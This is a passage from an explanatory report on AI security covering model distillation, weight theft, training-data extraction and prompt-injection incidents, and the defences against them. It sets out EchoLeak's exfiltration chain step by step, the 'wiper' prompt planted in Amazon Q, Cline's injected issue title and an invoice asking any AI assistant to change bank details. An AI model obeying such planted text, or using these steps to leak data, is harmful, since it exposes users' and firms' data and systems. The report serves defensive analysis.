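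Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller case in which someone sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts telling it to write its reasoning in the user's language, probably to copy its abilities in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Google blames private companies and researchers around the world for such attempts. OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

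The numbers of exchanges in Anthropic's accusations are probably about right, because Anthropic can count its own traffic. Attributing the exchanges to particular companies is harder. Anthropic relied on internet addresses, shared payment methods, request metadata and reports from other companies. It matched some Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and it saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. This is good evidence if Anthropic describes it accurately, but outsiders can't check the metadata. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports.

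In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backed the accusations in a joint advisory that named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't specify any.

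China's commerce ministry first rejected the accusations in July, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*). In September the ministry called the claims groundless and added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story Internazionale published as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

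Anthropic also alleges in its report that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period and passed off Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Some requests contained working passwords for company systems. China's internet regulator is now investigating both companies over the possible data leaks, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. A firm that rents a model should therefore ask where its supplier sends the prompts.

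### How good the copies are

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own model. Its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes training a much smaller open model, Qwen-32B, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The trained model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, while R1 scored 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained Qwen-32B by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, it scored only 47.0%.

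By that standard, the millions of exchanges in most of the campaigns were more than enough to improve a model. But DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, whereas Claude's imitators have to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. Mathematical answers are also unusually easy to check. An earlier experiment, reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), was much less successful. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained student models on ChatGPT's answers. The student models copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters but improved little on tasks that the training data hardly covered.

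This year's dispute centres on Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July. Moonshot says K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall, according to CyberScoop. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's performance came from Claude. SCSP acknowledges real engineering gains in China and warns that benchmarks can't separate them from the effects of distillation. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also pointed to a lack of evidence.

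Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, responded to the White House's accusation by pointing out that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3. He joked that if the accusation were true, Moonshot would deserve a Guinness record for training a frontier model in that time (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Fifteen days is far too short to build such a model from scratch, but it may be long enough to add some of Fable's answers in a last round of fine-tuning. His timeline therefore rules out only the strongest version of the accusation.

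Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who made the accusation, wrote in April that foreign companies can't replicate the full capabilities of American models this way, but that they sell cheaper approximations, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A slightly worse product at a much lower price may still do a developer more commercial damage than a perfect copy that a spy agency keeps to itself.

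### Stealing the file

An intruder who wants the weights has to find a machine that holds them, gain read access to the file, and move it out before anyone stops the transfer. Intruders often begin with stolen keys. In one criminal intrusion that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

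Insiders can skip most of the steps an outside attacker needs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's chips and data-centre software, not model weights, which would be far too big for a notes program.

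Weights have leaked through people who had permission to use them. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it for anyone to download. A year later the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models, which securing Mistral's own network would not have prevented.

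The standard work on this threat is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It describes 38 attack routes in nine groups. Most are familiar from other kinds of espionage. They include stolen credentials, malicious code, compromised suppliers, entry into buildings, and bribing or threatening staff. One group covers attacks specific to AI. The report ranks attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation.

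| Attacker level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Capable professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, corporate spies or an insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
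| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five attacker levels. A developer at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker and everyone below, but not a state agency. Reaching SL3 requires keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access to them and running a programme against insider threats. The higher levels require much stricter isolation and special hardware. Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was impossible at the time and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

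The levels are expert judgements, and nobody has tested them with attacks on the scale they describe. The staffing figures are also dated. Anthropic reports that lone operators using AI now sustain campaigns against several victims at once, which would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. An attacker with an OC2 budget may therefore be able to do some of what RAND expected only of OC3 attackers, and a developer that hasn't changed its defences since 2024 has probably become less secure.

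Developers say more about the security level they aim for than about the level they have reached. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard for Claude Opus 4. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state attackers that target Anthropic specifically, so its target is roughly RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale directly, recommending SL2 for models that could give substantial help with chemical or biological weapons and SL4 for those that could fully automate AI research.

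There is little outside evidence about which security levels companies have reached. The experts whom Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted in 2026 thought no single company could defend against state attackers, which suggests that SL5 is still out of reach. In the Cathedral intrusion, the intruders got into Anthropic's business systems but, by Anthropic's account, did not reach the weights, so the incident is little evidence of how well the weights are protected.

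### Training data

Attackers can also obtain training data through the model or through the computers that store the data. In the best-known inversion attack, from 2015, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues started with the name of a person that a face-recognition model was trained to identify, then adjusted an image until the model gave a high confidence score for that person. The resulting likeness was blurry, but skilled workers could use it to pick the person out of a line-up with up to 95% accuracy.

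Language models can leak exact text because they memorise some of their training data, especially passages that appear many times. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). The model eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. The team spent about $200 and found more than 10,000 memorised passages by checking the output against a large collection of web text.

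At two cents each, the passages were cheap, but they came out more or less at random, and most were already on the public web. An attacker who breaks into the database gets all of it, including rare records that the model never memorised, with names and dates attached. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet with no login. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, which could be read without tricking a model.

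For most firms, then, the database deserves protection first. The exception is a firm that has trained a model on private records and opened it to the public, because anyone can question the model, while the database requires a login. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation. Adding a measured amount of randomness during training limits what the model can reveal about any one person, but usually makes it less accurate. Deleting records that the firm doesn't need is a cheap way to protect against both kinds of attack, since neither a hacker nor a model can leak them afterwards.

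### What each defence stops

| Defence | Main cost | Attackers it stops | Attackers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Low, but heavy users complain | One person with one account | Networks of accounts |
| Identity checks | Staff time and lost customers | Casual imitators, simple fraud | Buyers of transcripts, thieves with valid keys |
| Hiding scores or reasoning | Low, but customers learn less | Exact copying of small models | Imitators who need only the final answers |
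| Isolating the weights | High, and it slows researchers | Outside criminals, many insiders | Insiders who control the isolation |
| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted while in use | High | Intruders and staff on the host machine | Attackers who know a flaw in the chip |
| Limits on outgoing data | Moderate | Thieves of large files | Imitators, thieves of small models |

Alibaba's peak volume shows why rate limits do so little against an organised imitator. Nearly 3 million exchanges a day across 3,500 accounts is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. A software developer running several coding agents could easily need as many. If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 a day, it would have angered such customers, and Alibaba could have kept up its volume with 30,000 accounts.

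Identity checks do more because they make every new account harder to open. Anthropic now asks suspicious customers to prove who they are and bans those who can't. It also tries to trace whole networks to one organisation, because if it bans accounts one at a time, the proxy service opens more. A stolen key gets around these checks because it belongs to a customer who has already passed them. By the first-way-in rule, distillation with a stolen key is an infrastructure attack. The furniture retailer could then have to pay for part of a campaign against a model it rents.

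As a more aggressive defence, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering answers slightly when a developer suspects distillation, so that the student model learns less from them. But it is difficult to identify the imitators accurately. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 accounts belong to imitators, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The developer would then give worse answers to 900 imitators and 990 honest customers. It would need a much better detector, or other evidence about each account, before using this method widely.

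All of these measures make distillation more expensive without preventing it. At three cents per exchange, an invented but plausible price, 151 million exchanges would cost about $4.5 million. That is less than half the budget RAND assumes for a routine operation by a leading state agency, and attackers using stolen cards would pay even less.

Limits on outgoing data work against theft because the weights of a large model take up so much space. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. An intruder could send that out in 47 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need 32 days at a megabyte per second, which gives the defenders time to notice. A busy service can't set the limit that low everywhere because it must leave room for customers' answers. The limit also does nothing against distillation, which needs far less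 data. If the average answer takes up four kilobytes, all of Alibaba's traffic on its busiest day was about 12 gigabytes.

### Where each kind of organisation should start

A frontier developer has to defend against both distillation and theft of the weights. Distillation is nearly certain to happen every year, while theft is less likely but could cost far more. If distillation costs a developer $50 million a year and a theft would cost $5 billion, theft is the larger risk when its yearly probability is above 1%. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the probability, but the case for protecting the weights is stronger for the developer's most advanced models. Rivals can't distill a model they can't access, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its restricted Mythos models. An unreleased model can still be stolen, and the thief would not be bound by the safeguards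 that kept the developer from releasing it.

Once a model is on sale, account checks become more urgent. Safeguards meant for another purpose can also hinder copying. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of Fable's filters against cyber misuse. It moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu employees considered weaker. If a developer protects only its newest model, imitators may settle for the previous one.

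Limits on outgoing data are useless for the payment company's small fraud model, because the file might be a few kilobytes, small enough to email. The company should begin with ordinary access controls, which it needs anyway to protect its customers' payment records. It should also round the scores it returns, which costs almost nothing and makes exact copying harder. TechBriefly's *Google Gemini targeted by massive distillation attack to clone AI logic* (2026) reports a warning from Google Threat Intelligence Group that a competitor could clone a model tuned for financial analysis. The group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, expects attacks on smaller companies' custom models to follow those on Gemini, though Google's evidence so far concerns its own model. Unless the fraud model is the company's main product, an expensive system for detecting extraction is hard to justify.

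A firm that downloads an open-weight model should spend nothing on hiding the weights, because they are already public. It still needs to check that nobody has tampered with the file and to secure the server that runs it. If the firm fine-tunes the model on its own records, the new weights may contain memorised pieces of those records, so it should guard the file as carefully as the records themselves.

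## Attacks that combine both kinds

An attacker who fools a model may still need a flaw in ordinary software to benefit from it, and one who breaks into a code repository may use that access to plant a prompt. The first-way-in rule puts each attack under one heading, but the cheapest defense may fall under the other.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Outsiders can't query it, but they can email someone who does. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that a single email could make Copilot send a firm's internal data to a stranger. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack:

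1. The attacker sends an employee a long email that looks like a collection of guides to onboarding, leave and other HR topics. The same instructions appear under every heading, so Copilot is likely to retrieve a copy whatever the employee asks about.
2. Microsoft's injection filter misses the email, because the attacker has worded the instructions for a human reader and never mentions AI.
3. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
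4. Copilot follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information it has retrieved and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
5. Copilot normally removes outside links and images from its answers, but it overlooks a format that puts the address on a separate line, like a footnote.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The page accepts images only from approved domains, so the attacker has used a Microsoft Teams address that is on the approved list and will fetch any other page. The request reaches the attacker's server with the data in it.

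The employee doesn't have to click on anything. In another line, the attacker asks the reader never to refer to the email, so Copilot doesn't list it as a source.

EchoLeak counts as a model-level attack, but its last two steps exploit ordinary web flaws. Microsoft could have stopped this version by correcting the link filter or removing the Teams address from the list, without making the model harder to fool. Neither fix would protect an agent that can browse the web, because the agent can send the data out itself. Rall, Bauer and colleagues got agents to do this with a planted web page in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), with success rates from 72% to zero depending on the model.

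Nobody has confirmed any harm from EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and said no customers were affected. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. These scores measure how bad an attack could be, so they aren't evidence of losses.

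Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, consider which defences would have broken the attack chain, though they ran no experiments. They expect that any of three would have worked: a stricter list of allowed image sources, a proxy that loads only signed images, or a person who approves the use of outside content. They doubt that markers around untrusted text would have been enough. Their table also gives a low rating to a rule that keeps outsiders' email out of answers about internal matters, but they write in the text that EchoLeak would fail under that rule. The claim in the text is more convincing, because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never retrieves.

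Customers may have had no way to apply that rule themselves. Ravia writes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. Microsoft may have added that setting later, since Reddy and Gujral report that its patches added such options.

### Amazon Q

In July 2025 an attacker went the other way, from infrastructure to the model. Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, has an open-source extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Anyone can propose a change to the extension by submitting a pull request.

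SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that the attacker proposed a code change on July 13. Amazon's build service could run proposed code automatically to test it, and AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, explains that code running there could read the repository's access token from the machine's memory. The token also allowed changes to the repository. The attacker used it to add code to the extension, and Amazon shipped that code to users in version 1.84.0 on July 17.

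According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the attacker planted a prompt that told an agent with access to files and the command line to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete cloud resources. The attacker didn't need conventional malware, because an agent that can run commands can delete files when told to.

Again, nobody has confirmed any harm. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the code did run on users' machines but failed because of a typo. The attacker claimed that the fault was deliberate and the aim was to embarrass Amazon. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its release, though far fewer may have received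 the malicious version.

Amazon could have stopped the attack by not running strangers' code on a machine that held credentials, or by giving the build a token that couldn't change the repository. On the user's computer, a rule allowing the agent to delete files only inside the current project would have limited the damage. A filter that checks incoming documents might have missed the prompt, which arrived as part of the product.

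In August 2025 Wiz found the same weakness in four other AWS repositories. They were meant to run builds only for approved users, but the check accepted any user number that contained an approved one. Wiz registered such a number and took over the repository for a JavaScript library that it estimates is present in 66% of cloud environments. AWS had added protection against reading tokens from memory after the Amazon Q case, but had left one process unprotected. AWS corrected the check within 48 hours and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

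### Cline

The attack on Cline, another AI coding tool, did reach users. The project used a bot built on Claude to sort users' problem reports. Willison (2026) explains that the bot could run commands and read and write files whenever any user opened a report, and that its prompt included the report's title. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a prompt injection in one of those titles.

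The attacker obtained the token Cline used to publish its software. On February 17, 2026, they published a version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. This version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. OSV (2026), a database of software flaws, describes OpenClaw as non-malicious, so the confirmed harm is unwanted software with broad access to people's computers rather than theft or deletion.

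A bot that sorts reports has no obvious need to run commands. Without that ability, it could have followed the instructions in the title and done little harm. A better filter might also have caught the title. Attacks with this many steps seem to be getting more common. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review that includes both researchers' demonstrations and real attacks, counts twelve incidents in 2024. In five of them the attacker gained a lasting foothold, and in three the attacker moved on to other systems.

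### Calculating the chain

A planted instruction has to get past several hurdles before it does harm, so the expected number of harmful takeovers in a year is a product:

hostile items read × share obeyed × share where permissions allow harm

Suppose the furniture retailer's agents read 200 hostile items a year and the model follows the instructions in 2% of them. In half of those cases, the agent has permission to do what the attacker wants. The retailer can buy a filter that stops 75% of hostile items, or restrict the agents so that only 5% of the instructions the model follows can do harm. These numbers are invented.

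| Defence | Calculation | Harmful takeovers a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × 2% × 50% | 2 |
| Filter | 50 × 2% × 50% | 0.5 |
| Permission limit | 200 × 2% × 5% | 0.2 |
| Both | 50 × 2% × 5% | 0.05 |
| Filter, after attackers adapt | 160 × 2% × 50% | 1.6 |
| Both, after attackers adapt to the filter | 160 × 2% × 5% | 0.16 |

With both defences, the retailer can expect one harmful takeover every 20 years. If attackers learn to reword their emails so that the filter stops only 20% of them, the filter alone leaves 1.6 harmful takeovers a year, which is not much better than having no filter. The permission limit still works, because rewording an email doesn't change what the agent's account is allowed to do.

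The table probably overstates the filter's benefit, even before attackers adapt. It assumes that the filter catches dangerous items as often as weak ones, but filters tend to be best at catching old tricks that the model would have ignored anyway. Without a filter, the model obeys four of the 200 items. If the 150 items that the filter stops include only one of those four, three remain, and the retailer is left with 1.5 harmful takeovers instead of 0.5.

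Attackers can also adapt to a permission limit by asking only for things the agent may still do. If this raises the harmful share from 5% to 20%, the limit alone leaves 0.8 takeovers a year. The retailer should therefore also limit the size of each action. If refunds are capped at $100, an attacker has to succeed 100 times to take $10,000.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job needs. David C wanted these limits placed outside the model, and *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) supports this view. It tested four models with carefully crafted attacks, which succeeded on average 91% of the time with one agent design and 79% with another.

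*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested how well limiting an agent's tools from outside the model stops attacks. The agents ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that refuses any call to a tool the agent doesn't have permission to use. They worked through banking and office-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data agents read. The share of attacks that succeeded was 48% when agents could use every tool and 7% when they could use only the tools each task required.

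With no attack under way, the limited agents completed 58% of tasks and the others completed 68%. With only 37 tasks, the difference could be chance, but a real loss of ten points would matter to a buyer. The test also favoured the limits, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's solution. A firm that doesn't know what its staff will ask next has to grant more permissions. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, an old, small model that is probably much easier to fool than current ones.

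In another test, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that did everything the attacker wanted. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when it could use every tool, and the limit blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%). A filter or a better-trained model would not have helped, because the attacker no longer had to persuade a model.

Someone who steals an agent's token is in much the same position. Suppose the retailer suffers one such theft every ten years, and a token without permission limits always allows harm. The expected number of harmful thefts is then 0.1 a year. The filter doesn't change that number, but a permission limit that blocks 73% of what thieves want to do cuts it to 0.027. The retailer bought the limit to protect against planted emails, but it's a shared control because it also protects against stolen tokens.

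This works only if the refund system itself enforces the limit. If the agent's application is the only thing checking refund sizes, a thief can bypass the check by sending requests straight to the refund system.

Every attack that got past Alhindi's limits used only tools that the task needed. About half of them paid the attacker through a function that the agent needed for paying a bill. *Progent* (2025) addresses this by checking the details of each call as well as the tool, so a rule can allow payments to known suppliers and refuse all others. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agents remained about as useful. Blocking whole tools stopped fewer attacks and left the agents less useful than *Progent* did.

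*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls least privilege necessary but considers writing the policies that set an agent's permissions an unsolved problem. Writing them is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a click on a button could trigger any kind of action. The tests don't measure the staff time needed to write policies, which for a small firm may be the largest part of the cost.

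### Separate identities and approval

If several agents share an account, a thief who steals its key can do everything that any of them can do. Separate accounts limit what a thief can do with one key, make it possible to tell from the logs which agent did what, and let the firm shut down one agent while the rest keep working. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the accounts agents use shouldn't be able to alter backups, because an attacker with such an account could otherwise destroy both the data and the copies.

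Dividing work among agents isn't enough to prevent attacks if the agents pass text to one another. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, seeing private data, and changing or sending something. Alhindi built a team of five agents that paid suppliers' invoices, each of which followed this rule. One agent read email and could do little else, while the coordinator could change suppliers' bank details.

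Alhindi then sent the team an invoice that included a request for any AI assistant to change the supplier's account. The request reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in seven of those. No money went to the attacker during the test, but the next payment meant for the supplier would have.

Alhindi fixed this by replacing the email agent with a simple program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. This is a cheap solution when a task needs only the same few facts from each email. It wouldn't work for complaints about cracked tables, because the retailer's assistant has to read what the customer wrote.

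An approval step requires a person to agree before an agent takes a risky action. It protects against planted text, and against a stolen token if the thief can't approve their own request. But people get tired of approving requests, and after dozens of them are unlikely to read the next one carefully. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the requests its coding agent makes and pay less attention as the requests pile up. Most of those requests were presumably legitimate, so 93% isn't an error rate.

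Asking users for confirmation less often also creates gaps. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that two of its coding products could run commands such as "find" and "grep" without confirmation. These commands normally just search files, but researchers had shown that they could be exploited through prompt injection.

### Isolated execution and data-flow rules

Isolated execution means running an agent's commands in a sandbox, where they can reach only certain files and websites. It limits what can be done by both an intruder who has taken over the agent's program and a model that has obeyed instructions planted in an email. As with network isolation, the weak point is whatever the agent may still reach, and an agent that searches the web needs to reach unfamiliar sites.

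Data-flow rules depend on what the agent has already read. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may see it. Whatever the agent produces inherits the labels of everything it has read. Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues built mostly at Microsoft, applies these rules to an agent's command line. It lets the agent send data out if everything it has read is trusted or if the recipient may see the data. A similar rule would have blocked EchoLeak's image request, because Copilot had read both a stranger's email and confidential files.

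Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three sandboxes on 17 office tasks, each run three times, and on 19 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker could dictate everything the model wrote once the planted text reached it. They ran the test both without approvals and with an ideal approver who allowed every harmless action and refused every attack.

| Set-up | Tasks done without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals | Tasks done with approvals | Approvals per completed task |
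|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 100% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% | 47.1% | 0 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

Flowsh's main advantage is that it needs approval far less often. An ideal approver could have made even the lax sandbox safe, but only by reviewing nearly seven requests per task. A real person reviewing that many would start to make mistakes. In the attack runs with approvals, Flowsh's first request usually concerned the attack.

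The standard sandbox did fairly well too. All three of its failures came from repeated runs of one attack, which altered a settings file for the code editor. A firm that already has such a sandbox could block changes to that file before paying for anything more elaborate.

Flowsh made completed tasks take 17% to 34% longer and use 17% to 55% more tokens, which the customer pays for. The test was also small. No attack got through in 40 runs without approvals, but that could happen by luck even if the true attack success rate were 7%. Flowsh's design is a better reason to trust the result than the test is, because it blocks forbidden flows by a fixed rule, whatever the model does.

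### The objection from usefulness

People want agents because they can do many things without asking, so tight permissions may remove the reason for having one. The strict sandbox stopped every attack, but without approvals its agents completed 2.2% of a separate set of coding tasks, compared with 77.9% in the lax sandbox.

Data-flow rules can also be a poor choice when the agent is already hard to attack. *SPA* (2026) tested them on an agent that makes its plan before it reads any outside text. The rules reduced successful attacks from four in 949 to none, but they also rejected about half of the agent's plans, which cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. Few firms would accept that loss unless a single successful attack could be ruinous.

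The loss depends heavily on how precise the limits are. Progent kept its agents useful by checking the details of each call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) likewise reports that its access rules caused almost no drop in completed tasks, whereas a design that isolated each application caused a drop of up to 34%. Both results come from the people who built the better-performing system, so a buyer should expect a somewhat larger loss.

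A firm can also reserve its tightest limits for work that involves text from strangers. Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that involved only trusted data, but 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Occasional approvals made up most of the difference. The retailer could let an agent that reads only its own stock records work freely, and restrict the assistant that reads customers' email.

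Some jobs still require the agent to act on what a stranger writes. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that arranging the agents better recovers only part of the lost usefulness, and suggests controlled exceptions to recover the rest. Refunds are an obvious candidate for an exception, because the requests always come from customers and a strict rule would block them all. The retailer could let the assistant pay refunds of up to $100 on its own and send larger ones to a clerk, but it would lose some money to small fraudulent claims, as shops with human clerks do.

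## What incident data show about frequency and cost

The 200 hostile items a year and the 2% success rate in the retailer's calculation were made up. To replace them with real figures, the retailer would have to know how often similar firms suffer each kind of attack and how much they lose. Published records cover ordinary break-ins fairly well but attacks that work through the model much less well, partly because the people who keep the records often have no separate category for such attacks.

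### IBM's survey of breached firms

Every year the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studies organisations that have had a data breach and estimates what it cost them. IBM sponsors the study and analyses the results (IBM, 2026). The latest edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 21% reported an attack on their AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

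The most common causes, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations and compromised APIs (interfaces through which programs send each other requests), applications or plug-ins. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls for their AI, and the most expensive incidents involved model inversion and prompt injection. Joos's *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (2026) gives two further averages from the study, one for incidents with an AI component and one for incidents without.

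| Type of breach | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Model inversion | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Any AI component | $5.33 million |
| All breaches in the study | $4.99 million |
| No AI component | $4.70 million |

The $5.33 million can't be the average for the 21% alone. If 21% of breaches cost an average of $5.33 million and the rest averaged $4.70 million, the overall average would be $4.83 million. For the overall average to reach $4.99 million, about 46% of breaches must have had an AI component. This larger group probably includes breaches involving unapproved AI tools. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that employees' use of such tools played a part in 43% of incidents.

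IBM's headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", counts breaches in which the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. The victims may not have had any AI systems to attack.

IBM concludes that many AI breaches come from weaknesses in the systems around the model, because it found similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors. But all language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, so the rates could be similar even if prompt injection had caused every incident. IBM also sells data security products, which is a reason to look closely at its numbers.

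### What 126 organisations can show

In a sample of 602 organisations, 21% is about 126. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reported a 2025 figure of 13% of 600, or 78 organisations. If both samples were random, a rise this large would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

The rise may still not mean that attacks became more common. In the 2025 edition, another 8% of organisations were unsure whether attackers had compromised their AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* (2025). If all of them had been victims, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%, so some of the increase could come from firms getting better at noticing attacks. More firms also use AI each year, which gives attackers more targets even if the risk to each system stays the same.

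The 21% figure covers only organisations that had already had a breach of some kind, so it isn't the chance that any given firm will suffer an AI breach. It implies that about 1% of all firms have a breach involving AI in a given year if one firm in 20 has a breach of any kind, or about 4% if one in five does. The study can't show which estimate is closer, and it leaves out attacks on AI that never led to a data breach.

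The causes are even less certain. The 27% share is only 34 of 126 organisations, and sampling error alone puts the true share between about 19% and 35%. The two causes add up to 54% only if no organisation named both. Some of the 34 cases may also have a common origin. For example, the theft of Drift's tokens falls within the study's period, and if several of its victims took part, one campaign would count as several incidents.

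These cases also can't be sorted by how the attacker first got in. A compromised plug-in might have leaked a key, which is an infrastructure attack, or it might have delivered planted text to the model. In the second case, the cause of the breach is a "surrounding system", but its type is prompt injection. IBM's list of the costliest AI incidents also mixes causes and types. Baker Donelson reports that it includes data poisoning, a type of attack, and cloud misconfiguration, a mistake that lets an attacker in.

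The 92% figure looks like strong evidence for access controls, and another IBM result makes it look stronger. Only 40% of all organisations in the study (about 241) used access controls on their AI models and data, while about 361 did not.

| | Organisations | Had an AI incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI access controls | 361 | 116 | 32% |
| With AI access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |

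Access controls probably reduce the risk by less than the 87% this table suggests. An organisation that has just had an AI breach is likely to judge its own controls harshly, and "proper" controls may be a stricter standard than having any at all. Firms that control access to their AI probably also patch faster and hire better staff. On the other hand, some firms without controls may have had little AI to attack, which would make the table understate the effect. A large effect would still fit with the way many of the attacks in earlier sections worked.

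### What the average costs mean

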